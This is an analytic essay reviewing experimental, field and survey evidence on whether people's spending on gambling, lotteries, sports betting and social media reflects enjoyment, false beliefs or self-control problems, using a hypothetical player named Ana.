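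Clark and colleagues then scanned the brains of 15 other people while they played. Near-misses produced more activity than full misses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two regions that also responded to wins. People who say that the brain treats a near-miss as a win often mean this. But activity in these regions rose whether the participant or the computer had picked the picture, while in the ratings only the participant's own near-misses were motivating. Activity in the striatum is therefore not enough to show that a player feels drawn to continue. People whose insula responded more strongly to near-misses tended to report a greater effect on their wish to play, but this result is tentative because the study scanned only 15 people and used a lenient statistical threshold.

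Even taken at face value, the ratings are imperfect evidence of "wanting", because Clark and colleagues asked people how much they wanted to continue, which measures conscious desire. Their explanation also relies on belief at least as much as on any motivational pull. In target practice, a near miss is a sign of improving skill and a good reason to try again. People may wrongly apply this lesson to slot machines, especially when they have chosen the picture and feel some control over the result. Continuing would then be a characterisation error, and Quong would not call it paternalistic to discount the choice to continue on that ground if the player was blamelessly misinformed.

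The motivation did not always affect behaviour. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) tested an idea the psychologist B. F. Skinner had proposed 66 years earlier, that near-misses reinforce play much as small wins would. They removed the wins. If near-misses are reinforcing, subjects who still see them should keep responding more than subjects who see only clear losses. Pigeons did not, and neither did people in a second experiment with the same design. Pisklak, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, said that casinos have plenty of other ways to keep people playing, and suggested that others repeat the test, particularly with problem gamblers.

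These experiments are evidence that near-misses don't work as a substitute for wins. They are weaker evidence against near-misses having an effect alongside wins, as they occur in real games. A similar gap appeared with scratch cards. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications, records a preregistered study by Stange and Dixon (2020) in which near-misses increased the urge to gamble but did not change how often people bought another card, so purchase data alone would have shown no effect.

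The most informative replications came from Clark's later group. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports a series of experiments that Palmer, Ferrari and Clark published as an article in 2024. The experimenters preregistered their hypotheses, recruited participants online, and had them play a simulated three-reel slot machine. On one spin in three, the first two reels matched and the third did not.

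In the first experiment, 169 people rated each outcome. Near-misses again made them want to continue more than full misses did. But they also rated near-misses as more pleasant than full misses, and the experimenters had predicted the opposite. The experimenters repeated the study with 148 new people and found the same unexpected result. In two further experiments, participants started the next spin sooner after a near-miss (170 people) and placed larger bets after one (172 people). Near-misses therefore affected behavior in these experiments, unlike in Pisklak's.

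Because Clark co-authored the replication, it is hard to attribute the reversal to researchers trying to discredit the original, and the two samples that found it total 317 people, compared with 40 in 2009. But the games differed, and choosing a picture and watching it slip past may be more frustrating than watching two reels line up by themselves. The way a reel misses could also matter. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* describes evidence that near-misses that stop just short of the payline are pleasant and motivating, while those that go just past it are unpleasant and discouraging. In the 2009 experiment, however, it was the near-misses that went just past it that made people want to continue. Experimenters do not yet agree on which near-misses motivate people or why.

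After the reversal, near-misses no longer show that players pursue what they like less, which is what made them such a good example for the argument about discounting. In the newer experiments, enjoyment and motivation rose together, as they would for someone who plays more because the game has become more fun. The extra play still may not be worthwhile. A near-miss could raise enjoyment slightly and motivation a lot, and we cannot subtract one from the other because participants rated them on separate scales. The larger bets are also a little worrying, since a near-miss on a slot machine is no evidence that the next spin will win.

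In any case, the older result would have been weaker evidence about enjoyment of a whole evening's play than it seemed, because participants said only how pleased they were with one outcome. Someone can be annoyed when a reel slips past the payline and still enjoy the game more because near-misses happen, just as a football supporter can hate seeing a shot hit the post but not want to watch matches in which nobody comes close to scoring.

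### Choosing uncertainty when nothing is spinning

Evidence that people enjoy uncertainty is most convincing when it comes from choices made away from slot machines. In *"Let Me Dream On!"*, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden (2014) used tickets for a real lottery and let participants choose between an earlier and a later draw. The later draw did not improve the odds or the prize, and it delayed any winnings. Many participants still chose to wait, and they reported mostly positive emotions while waiting.

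Loewenstein's model of anticipatory utility predicts this, if savouring extends to prizes that people will probably not win. "Wanting" explains it much less well, since a strong pull towards a prize should make people impatient for the draw. Some participants may have been putting off bad news rather than savouring good news, but the positive emotions suggest that this was not the main reason for most of them.

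The experiment supports the objection's premise about anticipation, but it does not establish how much people value anticipation. People who already have a ticket give up almost nothing by choosing a later draw, so even a faint pleasure in waiting would be enough to make them choose it. Other evidence, including a Dutch field experiment with free tickets, bears on whether that pleasure is worth the price of a ticket.

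Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015) studied something closer to play in *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*. In one experiment, participants could earn money by drinking 1.4 litres of water within two minutes. Some were offered $2 for finishing, while others were offered either $1 or $2, with equal chances. Only 43% of those offered the certain reward finished, compared with 70% of those offered the uncertain one.

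The uncertain offer is worth $1.50 on average and can never pay more than the certain one, so people were working harder for a dominated option, the kind that a utility of gambling can lead someone to choose. Shen and colleagues found that this happened only when people focused on the process of pursuing the reward, not when they focused on the reward itself. They propose that uncertainty makes the pursuit exciting, and that this positive experience motivates people.

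If that is right, Ana is paying partly for the fun of the pursuit, and an observer who discounts her spins because the outcome is poor has missed this. But the extra effort alone does not show that the experience was good, for the same reason that a rat's extra bites do not. The positive feelings are what support the explanation, and excitement is slightly awkward evidence because it can also strengthen "wanting". An excited person may be enjoying the pursuit, feeling drawn to it, or both.

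These results also resemble those in animals. Rats respond more vigorously to an uncertain cue but choose certain food when they can compare the two. People drink more water for an uncertain reward but lose that extra motivation when they think about the reward itself. Researchers who study rats tend to interpret the vigour as "wanting" or stress, while those who study consumers tend to interpret it as excitement. They differ partly because researchers can ask consumers how they feel and partly, I suspect, because the two fields set out to explain different things.

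### From an average to one player

"Wanting" can occur without "liking." Heck and colleagues review work in which experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, as rats approached a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats became strongly attracted to the rod, though nobody supposes that they enjoyed the shocks. But this attraction came from direct brain stimulation. Experiments with unreliable levers produced attraction through ordinary uncertainty but did not measure pleasure, and the near-miss experiments that measured pleasure found opposite results.

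A better experiment would give the same animals certain and uncertain rewards, and record their attraction to the cue and their facial reactions to the food. A human version would vary how unpredictable a game is while keeping its average payout, lights and sounds the same. It would ask players how much they were enjoying the game and how much they would pay to continue. If players would pay more to continue a less predictable game but did not enjoy it more, that would support discounting much more strongly than any finding about near-misses.

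Even that result would be an average, which can hide a lot of variation between people. Clark and colleagues' statistics allow a rough estimate of how much. Across their 40 volunteers, the average increase in the wish to continue after a near-miss was about 0.42 times the standard deviation of the individual increases. If those increases follow a bell curve, about a third of the volunteers wanted to continue *less* after a near-miss than after a full miss. The same calculation for pleasantness suggests that about a third found near-misses more pleasant than full misses. If the two effects were unrelated, only about 44% of the volunteers would have both found near-misses less pleasant and felt more motivated to continue, even though the averages showed both effects.

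Some of that variation is noise in the ratings, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. Someone who knew only that Ana was like these volunteers would still be close to guessing whether near-misses make her want to keep playing without pleasing her. Ratings from her own play would help, particularly if she gave them over many evenings and with different versions of the game. Converting them into euros would require more information, such as the price at which she would give up the game for a film she enjoys equally.

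## Field experiments and purchase data from lotteries, betting and apps

Several economists have tried to measure how much of real gambling and app use is a mistake. They usually attribute part of what people spend to false beliefs, such as thinking that a bet pays more than it does, and part to self-control problems, which means doing more of something in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. They attribute the rest to enjoyment. None of these studies measures "wanting" directly, so their estimates include it under self-control problems if people would rather be without the pull, and under enjoyment if they don't object to it.

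### Free lottery tickets

The most direct field evidence that anticipation is pleasant comes from a Dutch household panel. Burger, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *The joy of lottery play*, asked panel members in April 2015 how happy they felt that day, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then sent 1,100 randomly chosen members a €15 ticket for the State Lottery draw of 10 May, and sent nothing to another 200. Everyone answered the same question in the three days before the draw, and again just after it.

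Before the draw, the change in happiness was 0.40 points higher among people with a ticket than among those without one. The difference shrank to 0.25 points when Burger and colleagues adjusted for changes in life satisfaction. That adjustment is probably too strict, because a good mood also makes people rate their lives more highly. Both differences are fairly large for a lottery ticket, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation.

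However, ticket holders were no happier than they had been in April. Average happiness fell slightly between the two surveys, partly because it rained more during the second. The published averages imply that happiness fell by about 0.06 points among ticket holders and about 0.46 among people without a ticket. The result therefore depends heavily on the drop in the second group, which had only 122 people.

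Those 122 people are not quite a random group either, because Burger and colleagues separately counted another 49 who received no free ticket but bought one themselves. This left the comparison group with fewer lottery enthusiasts. Comparing everyone who received a free ticket with everyone who did not avoids this problem. The difference is then about 0.23 points based on the group averages, or 0.32 after adjusting for the buyers on the assumption that a second ticket adds nothing for someone who already has one. The effect remains, though it is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

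It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the lottery. A free ticket is a present, and €15 in cash might have cheered people up just as much, but the budget was too small to include a group that received cash. Burger and colleagues point out that people who had bought their own tickets gained at least as much as those who got them free, but there were only 49 buyers and they had chosen to play. Better evidence is that people who never thought about the lottery gained almost nothing (0.08 points), while those who thought about it gained 0.45. This is consistent with the pleasure coming from anticipation, although cheerful people may also daydream more.

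After the draw, people who won a small prize were no happier, relative to their own starting point, than people who never had a ticket. Most of the ticket's effect on mood came before anyone knew the result.

It is harder to establish whether that is worth the price. A ticket cost €15 and the expected winnings were €10.25, so a buyer pays €4.75 on average for a better mood during some part of the week before the draw. Burger and colleagues also asked people to choose between a ticket and sums of money, and 30% preferred the ticket to €25. Since anyone could take the €25, buy a ticket and keep €10, it is hard to accept this answer as a measure of what the ticket was worth to them. Burger and colleagues suggest that these people would pay more than €10 to avoid the nuisance of buying a ticket. The respondents may instead not have thought hard about a hypothetical question.

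The State Lottery paid for the data collection, though Burger and colleagues report that it had no role in the design or analysis. The experiment is good evidence that people can enjoy an uncertain reward before it arrives. But the draw happens only about once a month, so the result does little to help an observer value Ana's 600 quick spins.

### What lottery buyers would spend without bias

In a much larger project, *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) combine ticket sales with a nationally representative survey to try to estimate how many lottery tickets Americans would buy if they made no mistakes. The sales data are useful because jackpots change by chance. When nobody wins, the prize rolls over to the next draw, so economists can see how buyers respond to a bigger jackpot without worrying that the lottery raised it because demand was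 already high.

An extra dollar of expected value in the jackpot raises lottery sales more than three times as much as a dollar off the ticket price. In California, where the second prize also rolls over, a larger second prize has no detectable effect on sales. Lockwood and colleagues calculate that people buy tickets as though the jackpot were 221 times as likely as it is. Buyers would do this if they were savouring the size of the prize with little regard for the odds, but also if they badly misjudged a very small probability.

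The survey is meant to separate these explanations. It asked 2,879 adults how much they spent on lottery tickets and measured six possible sources of bias:

- feeling that they play too much, as a sign of poor self-control;
- poor financial literacy;
- mistakes in statistical reasoning;
- expecting to win more than the average player;
- false beliefs about the share of sales that lotteries pay out;
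- overestimating how much happier a large win would make them.

It also asked whether playing seemed fun, whether people enjoyed thinking about how life would be if they won, and how they felt about risk. Lockwood and colleagues then estimated how strongly each bias goes with spending among people who give similar answers about enjoyment and risk, and who have similar incomes, education and other characteristics. From this they predict what a person who now spends s dollars a month would spend without bias:

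Spending without bias = (s + 1) / exp(Σₖ τₖbₖ) − 1

Here bₖ is how far the person is from an unbiased score on bias k, in standard deviations, and τₖ is how strongly that bias is associated with spending. For financial illiteracy, τ is 0.123. If a man spends $20 a month and his only bias is a financial literacy score two standard deviations below the best possible, his predicted spending without that bias is about $15.40. When Lockwood and colleagues remove all six biases for everyone, predicted total spending falls by 43%.

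Adding the questions about enjoyment and the question about risk to the regression raised the share of variation in spending it explains from 16% to 36%, and reduced the apparent effects of all six biases. An analysis that left out enjoyment would have counted some spending by people who just like the lottery as a result of bias.

American lotteries return 60% of their revenue as prizes, but the average person believes they return only 29%. Taken alone, this bias reduces predicted spending by about 10%, so telling people the truth could lead them to buy more tickets. Some of the pessimism may not be a mistake, because the 60% is an average over all games, including scratch cards, which pay out more. The two big jackpot games, Mega Millions and Powerball, return roughly 30% of the ticket price, so someone thinking only of those games would have been about right.

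Lockwood and colleagues warn that their 43% figure describes associations and may not be the effect of bias. For example, a woman who spends heavily for some other reason may well answer the self-control question by saying that she plays too much, and the regression would then treat an effect of her spending as a cause of it. The standard for being unbiased is also demanding, since it includes answering all eight financial questions correctly and matching the best statistical score in the sample. Many people who fall short of it still understand that they will probably lose their two dollars.

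The regression can also err in the other direction. If someone finds the lottery fun partly because she misjudges the odds, it attributes her spending to fun. It would also do so if she felt an urge to play but didn't think she played too much. The remaining 57% of spending is therefore an estimate of what the six measures don't explain, which may be only partly enjoyment.

The welfare results depend on these estimates. In their model, Lockwood and colleagues find that the big multi-state lotteries raise welfare overall, and would still do so unless bias were more than about 2.2 times their central estimate. If bias were twice the central estimate, the heaviest spenders would lose, and the top tenth of spenders account for 56% of reported spending. But the overall figure includes the money that lotteries raise for state governments, which is larger than the benefit to players. That revenue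 is a good reason for a state to keep its lottery, but it isn't evidence that buying a ticket was good for the buyer, which is what matters in deciding how much to discount the choice.

Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton that the research began with doubts about whether lotteries had much value, but that people's enjoyment of them turned out to be real.

### Bettors who expect to break even

Sports bettors make the opposite mistake about returns, and it costs them much more. For *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) recruited Americans who bet at least weekly and had staked at least $100 in the previous month. The 444 people in the final sample linked their betting accounts, so the economists could compare what they said with how they bet. The median participant staked $153 a week.

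Brown and colleagues asked participants how much they expected to win or lose for every $100 they staked over the next 30 days. On average they expected to break even, but the average participant lost $7.50 per $100.

Paying participants for accurate predictions made no difference, so their optimism does not seem to be wishful answering. If anything, they remembered their past results as slightly worse than they were, yet they still expected to do better in the future. Half of them saw a summary of their actual results, similar to what some betting companies now provide, and on average their predictions did not improve. Brown and colleagues think that bettors may attribute their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill, in which case they would learn very little from an accurate record.

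The size of the error varied widely. About 9% of participants were too pessimistic about their returns, while 10% overestimated them by more than 20 cents per dollar. The best predictor was the share of their money that people bet on parlays, which combine several bets into one and pay only if all of them win. Bettors with a large share in parlays were more overoptimistic than those with a small share, by 18 cents per dollar. Brown and colleagues could not rule out zero overoptimism in the small-share group.

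Most of these people also enjoy betting. When asked for their reasons, 81% said it makes watching sports more fun, and 39% said they win money on average. These reasons can overlap, since a fan may enjoy a match more because he expects to win his bet. Brown and colleagues count this extra enjoyment as a real benefit and treat only the misjudged cost as an error.

To measure the total value of betting, the researchers asked participants what payment they would accept to stop using the linked apps for 30 days. The answers implied that, on average, betting was worth more to people than their overoptimism cost them, so a ban would probably make the average participant worse off. A critic could reply that the payment people demand also includes any "wanting". But anyone who used the 7.5 cents to dismiss sports betting altogether would have to explain this result.

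### Putting a price on self-control

Researchers can identify bettors who misjudge the odds by comparing their predictions with their account records. Self-control problems are harder to measure because no record shows how much people would have chosen in advance to bet. So Brown and colleagues offered participants a bonus for betting less and asked how much they would pay for it.

The bonus paid people 2 cents for each dollar they cut their betting below a personal benchmark over the next 30 days. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026) compares it to a swear jar. Each participant chose repeatedly between the bonus and various fixed payments, which showed how much the bonus was worth to them.

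Consider first someone with no self-control problem. He will like the bonus because it pays him, but he will value it at a little less than the cash he expects to earn, because he has to give up some bets he would have enjoyed. The average figures reported by Brown and colleagues work out roughly as follows:

- With the bonus, participants expected to stake about $274 less over the month, and to earn about $18.46.
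- The bets they gave up would have been worth about $2.74 to them, over and above their perceived cost. (A bettor drops a bet only if it is worth less than the 2 cents per dollar on offer, so the average loss is about one cent per dollar.)
- Without self-control problems, the bonus should therefore have been worth about $15.72.

Participants actually valued it at $17.58. The extra $1.86 is what they would pay to have their future selves bet $274 less, or about 0.7 cents per dollar. This figure was higher among people who said they bet too much, so the measure seems to capture a real desire to bet less.

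This method detects only the self-control problems that people foresee, because a bettor who wrongly expects to bet sensibly next month has no reason to pay for help. To check for unforeseen problems, Brown and colleagues compared participants' expected stakes with their actual stakes. People who fail to foresee their own lapses should underestimate their betting, but these participants slightly overestimated it. Brown and colleagues therefore took 0.7 cents as the whole of the self-control problem, less than a tenth the size of the error about returns.

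It is probably so small partly because of the sample. Only 20% of participants said they bet too much. Participants were also much better educated than weekly sports bettors in general, and they averaged 2.9 on a standard index of problem gambling, compared with 6.8 in a national sample of weekly bettors. People who feel out of control may also be reluctant to let economists see their accounts. Self-control problems are likely to be larger among bettors as a whole, and may be far larger for a minority.

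The two biases may also be connected. Someone who expects to break even has little financial reason to want to bet less, and the bonus might appeal to her more once she understood how much she was losing. The model excludes this connection by treating temptation as a fixed amount per dollar staked.

It also assumes that the choice made in advance is the better guide to what is good for the bettor, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge some economists dispute. If the pull of betting affects people in the morning as well as during the match, their morning choices will reflect it too, and the measured self-control problem will be zero however strong the pull is.

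### Why few bettors set limits

Betting companies already offer a commitment device that should suit anyone with a self-control problem. Customers can set a weekly limit on their stakes, and if they change their minds, they must wait before the company removes it. Among the participants, 93% had heard of such limits, but only 7% had ever used one.

Brown and colleagues suspected that inconvenience might be the reason, so they required half the participants to choose a limit for each account and showed them how to set it. Anyone who did not want to be restricted could enter up to $9,999,999. The chosen limits would have cut betting by only 3% on average, while removing the self-control problems measured by the bonus would have cut it by 7.7%. Limits therefore addressed less than half of the problem, even when setting one took no effort.

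The main obstacle seems to have been that many participants did not know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks. A limit that is sensible in a quiet week might be too strict during a major tournament, even for someone who would like to bet less in both. The bonus leaves people free to bet more if a good reason comes up, at a cost of only 2 cents on the dollar. This probably explains why it revealed self-control problems that the limits did not.

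If Ana has set no limit on her account, an observer therefore cannot conclude that she approves of how much she plays. The observer could learn more if she had set one, because participants without self-control problems almost never set a limit low enough to restrict them. Even then, given Toussaert's distinction, she might have set it to be free of a nagging temptation that she would have resisted anyway.

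Limits may be no more effective on a larger scale. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports that an analysis of a year of betting records from nearly 25,000 Australians found that most responsible-gambling tools had no effect. The finding doesn't show how many of those bettors wanted to bet less.

### Social media

Self-control explains much more of social media use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers temporarily paid some participants to use social media less, and gave some a tool to limit their future screen time.

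The payments test whether social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it now makes people use it more later. If people use an app only because they enjoy it today, their use should return to normal as soon as the payments stop. It stayed lower, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The limits test for self-control problems, because someone who is content with how much she will scroll tomorrow has no reason to restrict it today. Participants who could set limits used their phones substantially less.

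The bettors, by contrast, hardly restricted themselves at all. One likely reason is that more people are unhappy with their social media use than with their betting. Brown and colleagues note that over half of respondents in earlier research said they used social media too much, while 20% of their own participants said they bet too much. Another reason may be that an ordinary day's scrolling is easier to predict than next month's football, so a limit is less likely to stop people from doing something they really want to do.

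Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Demand for limits will therefore understate the problem, since people don't seek protection against lapses they don't expect. Using a model that accounts for this, they attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 Brookings policy brief by the same three economists, gives the figure as about a third, but it draws on the same experiment and so adds no independent support.

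People who propose discounting time spent on feeds often have a number like the 31% in mind. But the experiment did not change how unpredictable the feeds were. Some of the excess use may come from waiting for an occasional good post, and some from boredom or the habit of picking up a phone. A feed that showed only good posts might be just as hard to put down.

### How much to discount

The studies measure different things in different units, so their results cannot be put on a single scale, but they give a rough idea of where the mistakes are.

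| Choice | False beliefs | Self-control problems | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lottery ticket | Not estimated | Not estimated | Change in happiness 0.25 to 0.40 points higher before the draw |
| American lotteries | Poor financial and statistical reasoning raises spending, while pessimism about payouts lowers it by about 10% | Raise spending, though 71% say they play the right amount | Up to 57% of spending, with all six biases accounting for the other 43% |
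| Frequent sports betting | 7.5 cents per dollar staked | 0.7 cents per dollar staked | Worth more on average than overoptimism costs |
| Social media | People overlook how habits form | 31% of use | Up to 69% of use |

Suppose an observer knows only that Ana would stop playing if her expected loss passed €8, and borrows an estimate from one of these studies. If Ana resembles the average sports bettor, she underestimates her losses by 7.5 cents per euro staked, or €4.50 over an evening in which she stakes €60. Temptation adds another €0.42. Subtracting both from €8 leaves her play worth only about €3.08 to her. Since it costs her €6, she ends the evening nearly €3 worse off.

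If Ana has the bettors' self-control problem but understands the odds, the play is worth €7.58 to her, which is more than it costs. If she instead makes a milder version of the lottery buyers' mistake, and thinks the game keeps 15% of her stakes when it keeps 10%, she overestimates her losses by €3. She would then be willing to stop too early, and the play would be worth €11 to her. An observer who applied the sports bettors' discount to her in this second case would conclude that the hobby was harming her, although it is worth €5 more to her than it costs.

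All three versions of Ana play the same game, with the same unpredictable rewards, and stop at the same price. A discount based only on unpredictability would be the same for all three.

Discounting all use by the share attributed to self-control problems or bias would also be a mistake. Suppose self-control problems account for 31% of Ana's spins, so that she would have chosen 414 in advance but plays 600. A flat discount would take 31% off the value of every spin, but the estimate gives no reason to doubt the value of the 414 she would have chosen anyway. The other 186 are the doubtful ones, and even these may be some fun, just not enough to be worth the cent that each costs her on average. The same is true of the 43% of lottery spending associated with bias. Estimates like these help identify how much of an activity is excessive, but the rest may still be worth what people pay for it.

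One player might buy a loot box, a bundle of random items sold inside a video game, for the thrill of opening it. Another might buy one because it could contain the sword he needs to finish a level, and he might be happier if the shop sold the sword at a fixed price. Discounting both purchases equally would ignore the fact that only the first player wants the uncertainty.

Even within a single activity, one correction for everyone works poorly. Brown and colleagues calculated the best uniform tax on sports betting. Like a uniform discount in an observer's estimates, this tax assumes the same error in every dollar staked. They estimated the best rate at 5.17 cents per dollar, revised to 4.97 cents in a later version of the paper. At either rate, the tax achieves only about half the benefit of one fitted to each person's own bias, because it is too low for the most overoptimistic bettors and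 penalises those who know what they are paying for.

An observer who only wants to estimate welfare can make finer distinctions between bettors than a government, which could not set a separate tax for each one. Betting records already include the share of money each person stakes on parlays. That share is a far better guide to overoptimism than the unpredictability of the rewards, which is common to all bets.

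## Surveys and interviews with gamblers and app users

Spending records show how much people will pay to gamble, but not what the experience is like for them. To learn about that, researchers have asked gamblers how happy they are, why they play, and how many years of life they would give up to keep playing. They have also asked phone users which sessions they regret.

### Trading years of life for gambling

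In 2017, interviewers telephoned 5,000 adults in Tasmania and tried to measure the benefits and harms of gambling on a single scale. ACIL Allen's *Fourth Social and Economic Impact Study of Gambling in Tasmania* (2017) describes two methods, both adapted from research on the burden of disease. That research measures an illness by how much it reduces quality of life. If a condition reduces it by 20%, a year with the condition counts as 0.8 healthy years.

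The first method is the time trade-off. Gamblers chose between living ten more years without being able to gamble and living a shorter time while gambling normally and without problems. The shorter life ranged from five years to one week short of ten years. If someone would choose nine years with gambling over ten without it, gambling counts as 10% of that person's quality of life. Similar choices measured how much time people would give up to avoid the harm their gambling caused them.

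The second method is a version of the visual analogue scale, on which patients usually mark their health on a line from worst to best. Interviewers asked people by telephone whether gambling had made their lives better or worse, and by what percentage.

The two methods gave opposite results. On the direct question, 87% of the gamblers who gave an answer said that gambling had made their lives neither better nor worse, about 11% said better and under 3% said worse. The average was a gain of about 0.85% of quality of life per gambler, whereas the time trade-off gave an average loss of 1.7%. *Do gambling products provide positive net utility to consumers?*, a conference abstract on the same survey, adds the effects on other people and reports a gain of 0.05% or a loss of 1.9% per person.

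Both averages depend heavily on a few extreme answers. About half the improvement reported on the direct question came from the roughly 1% of gamblers who said gambling had made their lives 50% better. In the time trade-off, 5.8% of all adults would have given up five years out of ten to keep gambling, and 8.1% would have given up five years to escape its harms. Many people gave both answers. Confusion is the more likely explanation, since interviewers did not check whether people understood the questions, though an ambivalent gambler might sincerely mean both. ACIL Allen also warn that nobody had used the method to measure benefits before.

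The survey's figures for different types of gambler cover only harm. The researchers calculated them by converting answers to a checklist of ten harms into lost quality of life.

| Type of gambler | Number of adults | Average harms reported | Loss of quality of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 209,545 | 0.06 | 1% |
| Low-risk | 19,224 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Moderate-risk | 5,534 | 2.2 | 20% |
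| Problem | 2,383 | 5.6 | 41% |

Calculating a net result for each group requires an assumption about who gets the benefits. If every gambler got the average benefit implied by the time trade-off, about 5.5%, recreational gamblers would have a net gain of about 4.5% and problem gamblers a net loss of about 36%. Answers to the direct question suggest a much smaller benefit, so recreational gamblers would end up close to zero and problem gamblers would still lose heavily.

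The conversion probably exaggerates the harm to people with few problems. Someone who reports only having less spending money and spending less on things like eating out gets a score of two on the checklist, which the researchers convert into a 29% loss of quality of life. Every paid hobby leaves people with less to spend on other things, and we wouldn't say that buying a season ticket lowers a football supporter's quality of life by 29%. This matters less for problem gamblers, who report more than five harms on average, since only five of the ten items are financial. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2017) had earlier used both a visual scale and a time trade-off, and put the loss to problem gamblers at 44%, similar to that from severe alcohol abuse. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) point out that this approach attributes more total harm to low-risk gamblers than to problem gamblers, because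 there are so many more of them.

The scale is also too coarse for someone like Ana. The smallest improvement recorded on the direct question was 2% of a person's quality of life, so she could reasonably answer "neither" whether her evenings leave her €2 better off or €4 worse off.

### The French benchmark

Economists more often measure the benefits of gambling in money. Jeanrenaud (2024) reviews fifteen studies that estimate gambling's social costs in money, some of which also estimate its benefits. The review treats a 1999 report by Australia's Productivity Commission as the standard work. The commission counted benefits to social players as well as costs to problem gamblers, including their lost quality of life.

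*The social value of gambling* (Miéra, Massin and Eroukmanoff, 2023) estimated the value of legal gambling in France in 2019 by adding consumer surplus, the surplus of gambling companies and tax revenue. Consumer surplus, which is what an activity is worth to people beyond what they pay for it, was negative overall. The total for society ranged from a loss of €45 billion to a gain of €6 billion, depending on the scenario. In every scenario, the total was positive for lottery draws and scratch cards and negative for poker and sports betting.

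The estimate of consumers' loss comes from the rational benchmark, a method that Massin and Miéra (2020) had revised in an earlier article. It uses people who are not addicted as the standard for what gambling is worth, and assigns problem gamblers a loss based on how much more they spend.

A simplified example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a recreational player loses €5 an hour on average. Her first hour each month is worth nearly €10 to her and each further hour is worth 50 cents less, so she stops after ten hours, having gained €25. A problem gambler plays the same game for 40 hours. If he values each hour as she would, every hour after the tenth is worth less than it costs him, every hour after the twentieth is worth nothing, and he ends the month €100 worse off. But if his first hour is worth €15 more than hers and the value falls at the same rate, 40 hours is the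 right amount and he gains €400.

His play is the same in both cases, and the benchmark is based on the assumption that the first is true. Someone who thinks discounting is paternalistic would dispute that assumption, since some people may gamble more than others simply because they like it more. The benchmark is therefore not independent evidence that heavy players are making a mistake.

The assumption is not arbitrary, however. Surveys usually identify problem gamblers from their own answers about loss of control and bad consequences, which is some evidence that they are not just enthusiasts. But a man can truthfully say he gambles too much without meaning that ten hours would be right for him, and he might be happiest with 25. Using the benchmark also means taking recreational players' spending at face value, though some of them may believe, like the American sports bettors, that they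 will break even.

### Happiness and reasons for playing

In *The silver linings of lottery play*, Burger, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) used a British national survey in which nearly 7,700 people rated their happiness from 1 to 10. They matched lottery players with non-players of similar age, income, health, attitude to gambling and other characteristics. Players as a whole were not significantly happier. Those who said they often or always gambled for fun or as a hobby were 0.14 points happier than similar non-players, while those who played only for money were 0.11 points less happy, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

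Forrest (2015), in *The unhappiness of problem gamblers*, finds that problem gamblers have exceptionally low well-being, even after accounting for their circumstances. Gamblers with no sign of a problem, particularly men, report slightly higher well-being than non-gamblers. Forrest quotes British officials' view that gambling benefits many people slightly and hurts a few a great deal.

This pattern fits the idea that gambling for fun is good for people and compulsive gambling is bad for them, but it would also appear if gambling had no effect. Cheerful people may be more likely to describe what they do as fun. Depressed or indebted people may gamble to escape or to try to pay off their debts. Matching players with non-players helps only with differences the survey measured. The results for problem gamblers are also partly circular, because a questionnaire about the bad effects of gambling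 will tend to pick out unhappy people.

To separate cause from correlation, economists would need something that changes how much people gamble without otherwise affecting their happiness. Casinos opening in some towns but not others might work, but Forrest notes that gambling opportunities vary little across Britain. He says that neither correlation is evidence of causation. Randomly allocating free lottery tickets, as was done in the Netherlands, avoids this problem for a lottery, but nobody could ethically run the equivalent experiment on compulsive gambling.

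### Playing to stay in the zone

Some of the heaviest gamblers give a reason other than the fun, money and company that the British survey asked about. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll did fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, talking to people addicted to gambling machines. *Addiction by Design*, her book, describes a trancelike state that players call the "machine zone", in which worries, social demands and even awareness of the body fade. One player, a hotel worker called Mollie, spent her wages in two-day binges of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. According to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, she told Schüll, "The thing people never understand is that I'm not playing to win." Jackpots irritated another player because she had to wait while the machine added them up.

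These accounts are a problem for both sides. Suspense is a poor explanation of Mollie's play, since people feel little suspense about a result they do not care about. False beliefs are a poor explanation too, since these gamblers did not expect to win, and Schüll found "no real dupes" among them.

Unpredictability may also matter less than proponents of the variable-reward argument assume. Schüll describes how designers moved towards "dribble-feed" games, which take money slowly and return a steady flow of small wins. Players' losses vary less in size on these machines than on machines with rare jackpots, yet these are the kind that can draw people into the zone. Many of the wins are smaller than the stake, but the machine plays the same lights and sounds as for a real win. A player who knows that she will lose over the evening might still misread how she is doing from one spin to the next.

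On one reading, Mollie is buying relief. People pay for long baths, sleeping pills and bad television to take their minds off things, and an hour without worry may be worth a great deal to someone with a hard life. A survey question about whether the hour was fun would miss most of that value. On the other reading, she has lost control. Another gambler told Schüll that the machine was "a vacuum cleaner that sucks the life out of me", which is not how people usually describe something they are glad to have paid for.

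Both readings can be true of the same person. Each hour may bring real relief while the two-day binge creates the debts she needs relief from. An observer should then give the relief some value and also count the harm the binge does her over the following month.

The two readings differ on whether slowing machines down would help. Some governments have considered doing this, but Schüll calls it wrongheaded because players may just spend longer losing the same money. Yet more time for the same money is a better deal for someone who is buying time in the zone, provided that the slower game still absorbs her, while it means more hours lost for someone who cannot leave.

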